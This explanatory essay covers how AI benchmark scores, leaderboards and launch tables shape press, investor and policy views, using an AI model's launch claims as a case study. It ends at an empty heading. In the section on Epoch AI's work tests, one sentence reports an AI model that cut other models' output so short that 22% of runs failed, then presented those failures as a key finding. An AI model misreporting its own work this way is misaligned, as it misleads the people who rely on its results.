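# How benchmark comparisons shape public and investor views of AI progress

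## How a benchmark score becomes a public claim

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI models. Companies usually publish a launch post when they release a new model, and most of these posts include a table comparing the model's scores with those of its rivals. Journalists, investors and officials use these tables, often through one another's reports, to judge how fast AI is advancing and who leads.

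Benchmarks began as a tool for researchers, letting laboratories compare methods on a shared test. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that a lasting benchmark also defines what counts as progress and so steers later research. Benchmark scores now also reach people who cannot test a model themselves. Dave and colleagues treat AI capability as a credence good, the economist's term for something whose quality the buyer cannot judge directly, and scores substitute for that judgement.

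### The basic terms

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into small turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on whether the model finishes and how few actions it takes, measured against a baseline from about 500 members of the public who played the same games. ARC Prize bases its main results on a held-out test set of games that it keeps off the public site, which makes it harder for companies to train a model on them.

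A harness is the software around a model during a test, including the prompts, tools and number of attempts it gets. ARC Prize uses two harnesses. The standard one gives every model the same plain interface and lets it select notes to carry forward. The other, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features that the model's maker designed.

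The effort setting determines how much computation a model may use for each answer. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 38.6% on ARC-AGI-3 at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark score or users' votes. On 6 October 2026, the Vals Index, on Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* page, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 68.90%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 second with 67.04% and GPT-6 Astra third with 63.13%. The list showed only the best model from each company. Two other Claude models also beat Astra, with 66.97% and 65.83%, so Astra's third place was among companies.

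A composite index is a weighted average of several benchmark scores. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a prominent one, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Version 5.0 combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, has a weight of 15%, so a gain of ten points on it raises the index by 1.5 points. Five of the nine evaluations, which together carry 60% of the weight, use private test sets. The firm often changes the index's components, so a score is hard to interpret without its version number.

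Any of these figures may be self-reported, meaning the model's developer measured and published it, or may come from a third-party evaluation by an organization that did not make the model.

### Ratings from votes

Arena, a site formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks models without an answer key. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning which models wrote them. From many such votes Arena computes a rating for each model, the Arena score. The formula behind it is the one that chess players know from Elo ratings:

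P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra) / 400))

Here Ra and Rb are the ratings of models A and B, and P is the chance that a voter prefers A. Arena picks the ratings that bring the formula's predictions as close as possible to the actual votes. P depends only on the difference between the two ratings. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives about 64%, and a lead of 400 gives about 91%.

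Launch posts and headlines are often based on much smaller leads. If A leads B by 4 points, A's chance of winning a vote is 1/(1 + 10^(−4/400)), or about 50.6%, so A would win about 506 of 1,000 votes on average.

Voters can also declare a tie, which the usual method counts as half a win for each side. The 506 might therefore be 356 outright wins plus half of 300 ties, with 344 losses.

A rating computed from a limited number of votes is an estimate, and a confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the votes reasonably well. For a close contest with n votes, the 95% interval for A's share extends about 0.98/√n to either side. With 1,000 votes that is 3.1 percentage points, so an observed share of 50.6%, equivalent to a 4-point lead, is compatible with anything from 47.5% to 53.7%. In rating terms, A might be anywhere from 18 points behind B to 26 points ahead. It would take roughly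 29,000 votes between the two models for the interval around a 4-point lead to exclude zero, and until then they are in effect tied, even if one is ranked higher. Arena pools each model's votes against all its opponents, so its real intervals differ from this two-model example, but separating models this close still takes tens of thousands of votes.

### One score, from test run to headline

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Reporters and ARC Prize documented this figure unusually well.

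ARC Prize ran Astra at six effort settings in each of its two harnesses and published all twelve scores with their costs. The 99.9% score came from the provider adapter at high effort, in a run that cost $18,817. The best score in the standard harness was 62.7%, at maximum effort. ARC Prize's test code is open, so outsiders can repeat the procedure on the public games, but only ARC Prize can repeat it on the private ones.

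Many rows of a launch table get less outside checking than that. The same OpenAI post listed a score on an "internal hallucination benchmark", a test of how often the model makes misleading claims, which OpenAI wrote and ran itself. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, looked for the method in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, and found that it did not even give the number of test items (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Fortune).

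Inside OpenAI, different research teams calculate different scores and pass them to a central team for publication. The company also sent the press a draft under embargo, so reporters could read it early if they held their stories until a set time. The draft gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, but the published post gave 99.9%, a change that only OpenAI and the reporters who had the draft could have noticed. OpenAI told Forlini that adjustments between draft and final version are normal. In this case, there is probably a simple explanation. ARC Prize's grid lists both scores, 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, and a note in the post says its scores are "the maximum at any effort". Someone seems to have applied that rule only after the draft went out.

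Changes after publication are easier to catch because the Internet Archive keeps dated copies of web pages. Forlini used them to show that OpenAI's post listed Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2% at first, 2% a few hours later, and then 4.2% again. OpenAI said such revisions were fixes meant to give its best estimate, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run.

The comparison table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with dashes for three other rival models. In a footnote to Astra's score, OpenAI says that its own harness changed two settings "to better match real-world performance". Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the two OpenAI scores do not measure the same thing. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a very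 large gain over Sol, but the footnote does not include that score.

OpenAI's comparison table shows Astra behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index current at the time, with 61.2 to Claude's 65.7. Scores for rivals usually come from published leaderboards, according to Forlini, though OpenAI ran the Claude models itself on one medical benchmark. Readers can trace a leaderboard score to its source, but to check a score that one company measured for another's model, they would have to run the test again.

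Two news reports on GPT-6 Astra went up within seconds of 2 p.m. Eastern time, when OpenAI had planned to publish. Both headlines used the phrase with which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had closed a press briefing. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) led with Brockman's suggestion that the model might mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system as capable as people across the board, and gave no ARC-AGI-3 score. *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026) drew on launch materials that OpenAI had supplied in advance. Early reports of this kind rely mostly on what the company provides, and reporters may not find the score the most newsworthy part.

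Coverage that did report the score could leave out the test conditions. The technology site The Next Web printed 99.9% against 7.8% in its launch coverage without mentioning the harnesses. It corrected the omission in a follow-up, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Any reporter could have checked the comparison by the end of launch day, since ARC Prize had by then published both results, along with the sentence "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

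Analysts made broader claims that relied less on benchmark results. *高盛交易台主管：OpenAI的Astra模型“脱颖而出”*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reported a market note by Rich Privorotsky, who heads a trading desk at Goldman Sachs. Privorotsky thought that Astra had pulled away from its peers and might be the breakthrough that investors optimistic about AI had been waiting for. He argued that cheaper models let firms do the same work for less, while smarter ones create new uses. Morgan Stanley argued similarly on 7 September that a broader range of abilities makes more kinds of work worth paying for, according to 龙's *GPT-6 Astra真正的意义*, on the same site. Both arguments rest on a general leap in ability rather than a particular score. Analysts could have checked this against Artificial Analysis' own tests, which put Astra level with the model it replaced on the firm's main index.

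Officials have the formal power to ask for more than a benchmark table, but little of that power applies before a launch. The US review of new models before release is voluntary, and the European Commission can use its powers to evaluate a model only once it is on the market (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). Neither arrangement requires anyone to verify a comparison chart. The framework that Dave and colleagues built to simulate this system assumes that regulators cannot observe a model's abilities directly and act on leaderboards, technical reports, audits and news coverage. That assumption may soon fit the United States less well. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

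### The main independent evaluators

Eight organizations do much of the third-party AI testing that the press and investors see. Some of them earn money from the companies whose models they test.

- Epoch AI, a research group, runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and tracks long-run trends in AI.
- METR, a non-profit, estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, an AI agent can finish on its own.
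- Artificial Analysis, a firm, publishes the Intelligence Index and compares models' prices and speeds.
- Arena ranks models by the blind votes of its visitors.
- ARC Prize, a foundation, builds the ARC-AGI series and runs models on it.
- Vals AI, a firm, tests models on work in fields such as finance, software and healthcare, and writes many of its own benchmarks.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks.
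- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models with an eye to national security.

### Three views of the comparisons

Observers disagree about the value of benchmark comparisons. Some see the results as good evidence of progress, imperfect in detail but right about the direction and rough size of the gains. Others see the comparisons mainly as marketing, because the company that benefits from a table also chooses its benchmarks, rivals and test conditions. A third group thinks scores matter less than price, products and access, which determine what people use. The disagreement is partly about what a score shows about a model, including how far selective reporting (publishing favourable results and leaving out others) and differing test setups make scores misleading, and whether independent evaluators change how people receive a claim.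 It is also about how news coverage, share prices, funding and policy change after a score is published, and whether the score caused those changes. Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, rose after Astra's launch, but the launch also included a new product and a claim about AGI, so it is unclear from the rise alone how much the 99.9% score contributed.

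## The view that benchmark results are good evidence of progress

Researchers who think audiences are right to react to benchmark scores usually base their case on many tests over several years rather than on the scores published at one model's launch. They argue that different benchmarks mostly rank models similarly, that rankings hold up when someone repeats a test with new questions, and that people who doubted the scores have usually expected too little of AI.

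### Many benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark can tell models apart only for a short time. At first it is too hard and every model scores near zero. A year or two later it is too easy and they all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one numerical scale. They used 1,324 scores, some from tests that Epoch AI had run itself and the rest from outside sources, and assumed that every score follows one formula:

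score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The Arena score uses the same kind of curve, with a second model in place of the benchmark. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. The slope α sets how quickly the score rises as capability grows.

Nobody can measure C, D or α directly, so a program searches for the values that best reproduce all 1,324 scores. Zero on the scale is set at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning.

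The example below uses three capability values from the paper and two invented benchmarks, with difficulties of 2 and 3 and a slope of 4.

| Model | C | Score on easier test (D = 2) | Score on harder test (D = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 17% | 0.4% |
| o1, high effort | 2.28 | 75% | 5% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 2.65 | 93% | 20% |

The easier test can separate GPT-4 from weaker models, but the harder one cannot, since they would all score about zero on it. Given the slope, the formula turns GPT-5's scores of 93% and 20% into a difficulty gap of one unit between the tests. A model that took only the easier test can then go on the same scale as a model that took only the harder one.

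On this scale, the best models of their day gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues repeated the calculation 100 times, each time dropping a random subset of the benchmarks, and got a median of 0.54. The trend therefore does not depend on a few favorable benchmarks. They also checked for strategic reporting by companies and found no statistically significant effect.

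They also compared their scale with METR's estimates of how long a task each model can finish, known as time horizons. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and checked it on the others. The R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.85. Single benchmarks predicted time horizons less well, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data. On the fitted line, a gain of 0.55 units in capability corresponds to a time horizon 7.6 times as long.

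That fit is weaker support than it looks, because both measures rise steadily over time and any two such series will correlate. Comparing benchmarks with each other also cannot reveal a flaw they share. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their set of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that test conditions often differ from those in real products.

Google DeepMind, whose models the method ranks, funded the study, and two of the five authors work there. The other three work at Epoch AI, which says it has since built the method into its Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI describes the index as an independent product and says it has full rights to it. The code is public, so anyone can rerun the study, though rerunning it would not show whether the benchmarks were well chosen.

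A more serious problem is that abilities that grow at different rates cannot be summarized by one number. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall score predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, an image-based benchmark. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A separate Epoch AI analysis of much the same data found a second dimension, which its author named "Claudiness", that combines strength in coding with weakness in vision and mathematics.

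An average across benchmarks can be misleading about the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated this gap at about four months across general benchmarks. In October First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave ten problems to five systems and had thirty experts grade the answers. The only system built on an open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, solved none. Reviewers found it generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025, which implies a lag of at least ten months. That figure is rough because it rests on one system and ten problems, but an official or investor who relied on the four-month average would have underestimated the gap in mathematics.

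Translating the scale into human terms is harder still. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise* tried to mark where people of different skill levels would fall on it, but warned that data on human performance are sparse. One reader replied that both average people and experts are still employable, so the results show only that AI can do increasingly complex tasks. The objection is fair, because doing an expert's job takes much more than matching the expert's test score.

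### Rankings that survive a retest

The best-known retest of a benchmark is of ImageNet, in which a program must name the object in a photograph. For most of a decade, researchers competed on the same public test images, and many suspected that newer models had simply adapted to them. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took photographs from Flickr, the source of the originals, had crowd workers label them under closely matched instructions, and ran existing models on 10,000 of them.

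Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model dropped from 83% to 72%, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field. The order of the models hardly changed, however, and a straight line described the relation between old and new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

ResNet-152, a widely used model, scored 78.3% on the old images and 67.0% on the new ones, where the line predicts 66.7%.

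The slope of 1.11 is evidence against the suspicion that researchers had been tuning their models to the old images. If they had, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy on the new images, because they had been tuned the most. Instead, they lost the least. The best model lost 10.7 points, while the much older AlexNet lost 12.5. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the images on which the crowd workers agreed most, average accuracy rose to 2 points above the original. They did not rule out every form of overfitting, since a loss that affected all models equally would not change their order.

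Small choices in making the test therefore changed the headline percentage a lot but mostly left the ranking intact. The ranking was less stable at the very top, where the first-place model fell to third on the new images and the fourth-place model rose to first. The two had been 0.4 points apart on the old test, and both scored 72.2% on the new one. Launch tables often compare models whose scores are about this close.

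In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, machine-learning researcher Moritz Hardt argues that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though scores do not. He uses this to explain why the field advanced despite putting its test data on the internet, against statisticians' advice to keep such data locked away. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot to differ from ImageNet as much as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

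Hardt does not think this reassurance extends to language models. They are trained on huge, barely filtered collections of web text, so an evaluator cannot know what was in a model's training data, and a weaker model may score higher because it happened to be trained on similar questions. Private test sets reduce this problem, though they don't control how much a company has trained its model on tasks of the same type.

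Newer benchmarks also combine many tasks into one ranking, and the method of combining them can change the winner. Suppose a leaderboard adds up each model's rank on three tasks, and the lowest total wins. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses the third, so A leads with 4 points to B's 5. Now add two models that finish below both A and B on the first two tasks but between them on the third. A drops to fourth on the third task, which raises its total to 6, so B takes the lead with 5 even though neither model has changed. Adding models cannot change the order of A and B under an average of raw scores, but that order still depends on how the tasks are weighted.

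### Forecasts that were too low

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most groups had expected too little progress. Todd, a writer on AI, had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. These results count against the view that benchmark scores mainly produced hype, which would have led people who followed them to expect too much.

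Forecasts most clearly underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark where a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours and the hardest take days. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most forecasts. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year earlier.

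*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, so the FrontierMath forecast and the 94% refer to different versions of the benchmark. Wrong answers in the key limit how high a model can score, and fixing them probably caused part of the later rise. The forecast was still too low, because models had passed 32% well before the correction.

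Todd attributes the error partly to misreading small numbers. A rise from 2% to 4% looks trivial, but it can represent about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Under the formula of Ho and colleagues, if models gain 0.55 units a year on a benchmark with a slope of 4, a score of 2% becomes 16% after one year, 62% after two and 94% after three. A straight line through the first two scores would give 30% for the second year. Todd was also unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and often forecast a rate halfway between the old and the new. Ho and colleagues found the same change of pace, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, though their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

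"Almost everyone" is too strong, though. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, predictions for 2025 alone were much better. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on a benchmark of AI research tasks, but 20 points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking skills. People who follow the field closely seem to do reasonably well when predicting one year ahead. The larger misses Todd cites came from less specialized groups or longer horizons.

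Forecasts also don't show how people read a launch post. A reader can overrate one company's score and still underestimate progress over the next two years. Todd advised allowing six to 18 months for what company leaders, whose firms publish the launch tables, said would happen in six.

Mathematics offers the best check on whether rising scores reflected a real ability, because a proof has value outside any benchmark. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude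 models, proved the Riemann hypothesis that November. Daniel Litt, a Toronto mathematician who had bet in 2025 against AI writing a paper worthy of a prestigious journal, had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. People who took the FrontierMath scores seriously in 2025 would have been less surprised by these results than people who dismissed them.

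Famous proofs do not replace benchmarks, because companies announce successes and seldom report failures. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, therefore chose 68 open problems in advance and gave five AI systems $300 to spend on each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the other systems solved none. A few weeks after its release, Astra also answered seven of First Proof's ten problems correctly. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), reported that Astra had solved the last unsolved problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier, so some AI had solved each problem in that tier at least once. These results can all be true because the tests differ in difficulty. A reader who sees a score such as 94% learns little about how good AI is at mathematics without knowing how hard the questions were.

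### From the trend to one company's claim

A single company's claim can be wrong even when the overall trend is well supported. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath with a Python tool, while Epoch AI's own run gave 11%. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* discusses this discrepancy. With the slope of 4 assumed above, the gap is about 0.33 units of capability, or seven months of progress at the average rate.

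An error of that size matters little when measuring progress over several years. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart, and no plausible dispute about test conditions would reverse their order. The error matters a great deal when comparing rival models, because the ten best models in the study by Ho and colleagues were all within about 0.2 units of one another. One favourable test setup could move a model from the bottom of that group to the top. The argument from many benchmarks therefore supports investors and officials who conclude that AI is improving quickly, but it gives much less support to claims like the one in the Goldman Sachs note that Astra had pulled away from its peers.

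## The view that benchmark comparisons work mainly as marketing

The table of benchmark scores released with a new model is an advertisement as well as a set of measurements. Critics who see these comparisons mainly as marketing argue that even an accurate score can mislead buyers, reporters and officials about what a model can do, and that the rewards for high scores make the problem worse over time. They seldom claim that companies invent numbers.

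In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described the model filling out forms, updating customer records and organizing calendars, then offered its "state-of-the-art evaluation results" as support. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task in simulated timings, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. These results help a customer who already uses Sol, but not one choosing between Astra and a Claude model, and no one could tell from them how often Astra would damage a customer record.

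According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic had also tested its new model against Sol. Neither company could yet test the other's new release, so the choice was innocent. Still, OpenAI's charts showed Astra ahead almost everywhere, while Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.1 first on its top two indices.

### Who decides what a score means

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that the problem starts with a benchmark's design, before any company runs the test. Designers choose the questions and name the ability they stand for, and narrow performance on those questions then becomes public evidence of "reasoning" or "safety". Researchers call the match between a test and the quality in its name construct validity, and benchmark makers often don't check it. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that more than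 half started from a disputed definition of what they measured or no definition at all, and nearly half came without any argument or data to show that they measured it.

The company with the top score gains downloads, citations and trust, so other developers aim at the same test. Competing becomes more expensive, and the rewards go to a few well-funded companies. This hurts smaller labs and users whom the test makers did not have in mind. Kraft and two colleagues examined 20 question-answering benchmarks and found that several had too many questions about men and Western places. A company can present a high score on such a test as evidence that its model knows about the world, although the questions mostly cover one part of it.

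This account does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith. Branford and Kraft borrow the idea of structural injustice from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who used it for harm that arises when many people follow normal practices that each of them could defend. They do suspect some companies of deliberate misconduct, though they add that widespread misconduct is hard to prove. They point to Meta's Llama 4, whose results "were fudged a little bit" in the words of Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and to OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, which OpenAI and the benchmark's developer did not disclose at first. They also advise skepticism about claims that AI is nearly human, because the people who profit from that belief are also the ones the public treats as best informed.

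A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check a score, but it doesn't make the score wrong. The evidence about missing definitions is stronger, though it mostly casts doubt on what a test claims to measure. If the makers of a "reasoning" test never defined reasoning, a reader learns little about reasoning from a score of 90%, but a model that scores 90% is still better at those questions than one that scores 60%. Branford and Kraft go too far when they write that many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public and shut outsiders out of the debate. FrontierMath, one of their main examples of a compromised test, consists of hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote, and a model that solves more of them without having seen them in training has become better at mathematics.

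### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to push it up. In AI, high scores bring attention, customers and investment, so developers put more of their effort into the abilities that benchmarks cover, and scores rise faster than the models' usefulness.

Suppose a benchmark weights coding at 70% and clear writing at 30%, while a typical customer cares 40% about coding and 60% about writing. A developer has enough effort to raise one of the two abilities by ten points. Raising coding adds 7 points to the score and 4 to the customer's satisfaction, while raising writing adds 3 to the score and 6 to satisfaction. A developer whose funding depends on the score picks coding. Nobody has cheated and the customer is better off, but the score has risen 3 points more than the customer's satisfaction.

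The gap between benchmark scores and customer satisfaction grows faster if developers can train for the test itself. Branford and Kraft mention a common suspicion that developers choose training examples that closely resemble the tasks in SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark. This might raise a score by ten points while barely improving customer satisfaction.

Goodhart's law implies that a benchmark becomes a less reliable measure once developers optimize for it, but not how much less reliable. When Recht and colleagues retested ImageNet models on new photographs, they found little sign that years of competition on the same images had distorted the models' ranking. Researchers had much less money at stake in the results then.

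### Benchmarks that wear out

Even without any tuning, a benchmark loses information as models improve. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this with a simple model:

score = q + ξ + ε / B

Here q is the model's true quality, ε is random noise, and ξ is bias, including the effects of leaked questions and tuning to the test. B is the benchmark's validity, meaning how well its questions separate the best current models. A question adds most to B when its difficulty matches those models' ability, and adds less if it has leaked into training data.

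Suppose an invented benchmark has three questions of difficulty 1, 2 and 3, and each contributes e^(−x²) to B, where x is the distance between its difficulty and the best models' ability. When ability is 2, the contributions are 0.37, 1 and 0.37, so B is 1.74. When ability reaches 4, the first two questions contribute almost nothing and B falls to 0.39, which makes the noise in every score about 4.5 times as large. If the hardest question has also lost half its value through leaks, B is 0.20 and the noise is more than eight times its original size.

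Subtracting one model's score from another's gives the lead that a launch table reports:

lead = (qA − qB) + (ξA − ξB) + (εA − εB) / B

If two companies tune their models to a test equally, both scores are too high, which misleads people who use them to judge progress, but the lead is still fair. If one company tunes harder, the extra points look like better quality and mislead people who compare the two companies.

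Replacing worn-out questions gets harder because only a few experts can write problems that defeat the best models. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a new question rises faster and faster as models improve. A benchmark's maker receives only part of its value, because everyone can use the published scores, so private makers invest less than would be best for society. Whoever controls the benchmarks has what Esposito and Zhang call "epistemic power over the narrative of AI progress". They recommend keeping live questions private, publishing the procedures, and paying for new tests partly with public money. Their algebra gives the direction of each effect but not its size, and they say that benchmark scores are not useless.

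### A simulated market

The private questions that Esposito and Zhang recommend are a common answer to Goodhart's law. Dave and colleagues tested that answer in a simulated market with six AI companies, one benchmark evaluator, one media actor, one regulator, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of consumers. Language models make the decisions for the companies, the regulator and the funders in one version, and fixed rules determine them in the other. The media actor and the consumers follow rules in both.

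Each company has a hidden skill level in six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work (tasks a model carries out in several steps by itself). A run lasts 40 rounds, each representing a month, and every round follows the same steps.

1. The companies divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, and their skills change accordingly.
2. The evaluator scores every company and publishes a leaderboard. A published score never falls, because the evaluator keeps each company's best result so far, lucky draws included.
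3. The companies compare their scores with what they expected and revise their guesses about which abilities each benchmark rewards.
4. Incidents such as safety failures happen at random, and the media cover the round.
5. Consumers choose a company, partly by leaderboard position. The regulator responds to incidents, and funders send more money to high scorers, which enlarges those companies' budgets in the next round.

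In the simulation, benchmark scores influence which company consumers choose, but their satisfaction depends only on the company's true skills and on what they need. Dave and colleagues calculate a gap for each benchmark by subtracting satisfaction from the published score, using mainly the consumers whose needs resemble what the benchmark tests. A positive gap means consumers get less than the score suggests. Some gap is built into the simulation because its benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than consumers do.

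Dave and colleagues then compared a market with only public benchmarks to one with only private ones. The simulation has no actual questions that could leak, so they represented privacy by shifting each benchmark's scoring weights somewhat away from the public ones. With private tests, the gap narrowed on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened on Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs with language models. In the version with fixed rules, the gap narrowed on nine benchmarks.

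Clinical Reasoning mostly rewards knowledge. The benchmarks as a whole reward reasoning more, so the simulated companies had become better at reasoning. The private version of the test gave more weight to reasoning and less to knowledge, so scores rose although no model had improved. In an invented example, a company with 0.6 in reasoning and 0.4 in knowledge scores 0.47 if knowledge counts for 65% and reasoning for 35%, and 0.50 if the private test counts them equally. If customer satisfaction stays at 0.45, the gap between score and satisfaction grows from 0.02 to 0.05.

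In the rule-based runs, more than 90% of the change came from scoring the same skills with different weights, and very little came from companies behaving differently when tests were private. The companies' earlier choices still mattered, because applying the new weights to their starting skills gives the wrong direction of change on three benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks also mattered. When Dave and colleagues included a test of professional expertise from the start, Clinical and Legal Reasoning never widened in the rule-based runs.

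The simulation generates hypotheses but does not measure the real world, and Dave and colleagues write that it "predicts no real market". Its designers set the benchmark weights and the consumers' needs by judgment, and no real customers reported how satisfied they were. Its most useful hypothesis is that a private test can reward the wrong ability as easily as a public one. Someone could check this by comparing real users' ratings with scores on public and private versions of the same benchmark.

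### Work that an employer would accept

In October 2026, Epoch AI looked for a gap between benchmark scores and usefulness by giving six models 11 tasks from its staff's regular work, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task without human help.

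In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Epoch AI graded AI models' work against the requirements it would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch was happy to hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. The report warns against reading this as two-thirds of the way to automation, since an employee who handed in any of this work would have had it rejected or sent back for revision. In one pilot experiment, Astra limited the length of the tested models' output so severely that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

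In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied for first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on Epoch's work Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center.

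An employer who took the tie on the index to mean equal usefulness would have been wrong about this office, partly because an index can hide opposite strengths by averaging them. When the earlier GPT-6 Astra came out, it led Fable 5.1 on the overall index by 166 to 164. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software by 164 to 167.

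The 17-point figure is also rough. In a set of 11 tasks, like October's, two tasks that one model completed perfectly and the other failed entirely would create an 18-point gap. Epoch AI's standards, including its preferences about charts, are those of one small research group.

Another work-based test from the same month gave the opposite order. The research firm SemiAnalysis built GDPx from 206 tasks in 11 fields. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they thought it weak at software engineering. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) explain that they chose the fields where they expect AI to earn the most and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. OpenAI could truthfully advertise its GDPx result, and Anthropic its result on the other test, so Branford and Kraft's point about who chooses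 the questions also applies to tests of real work.

### When an advertisement is also a measurement

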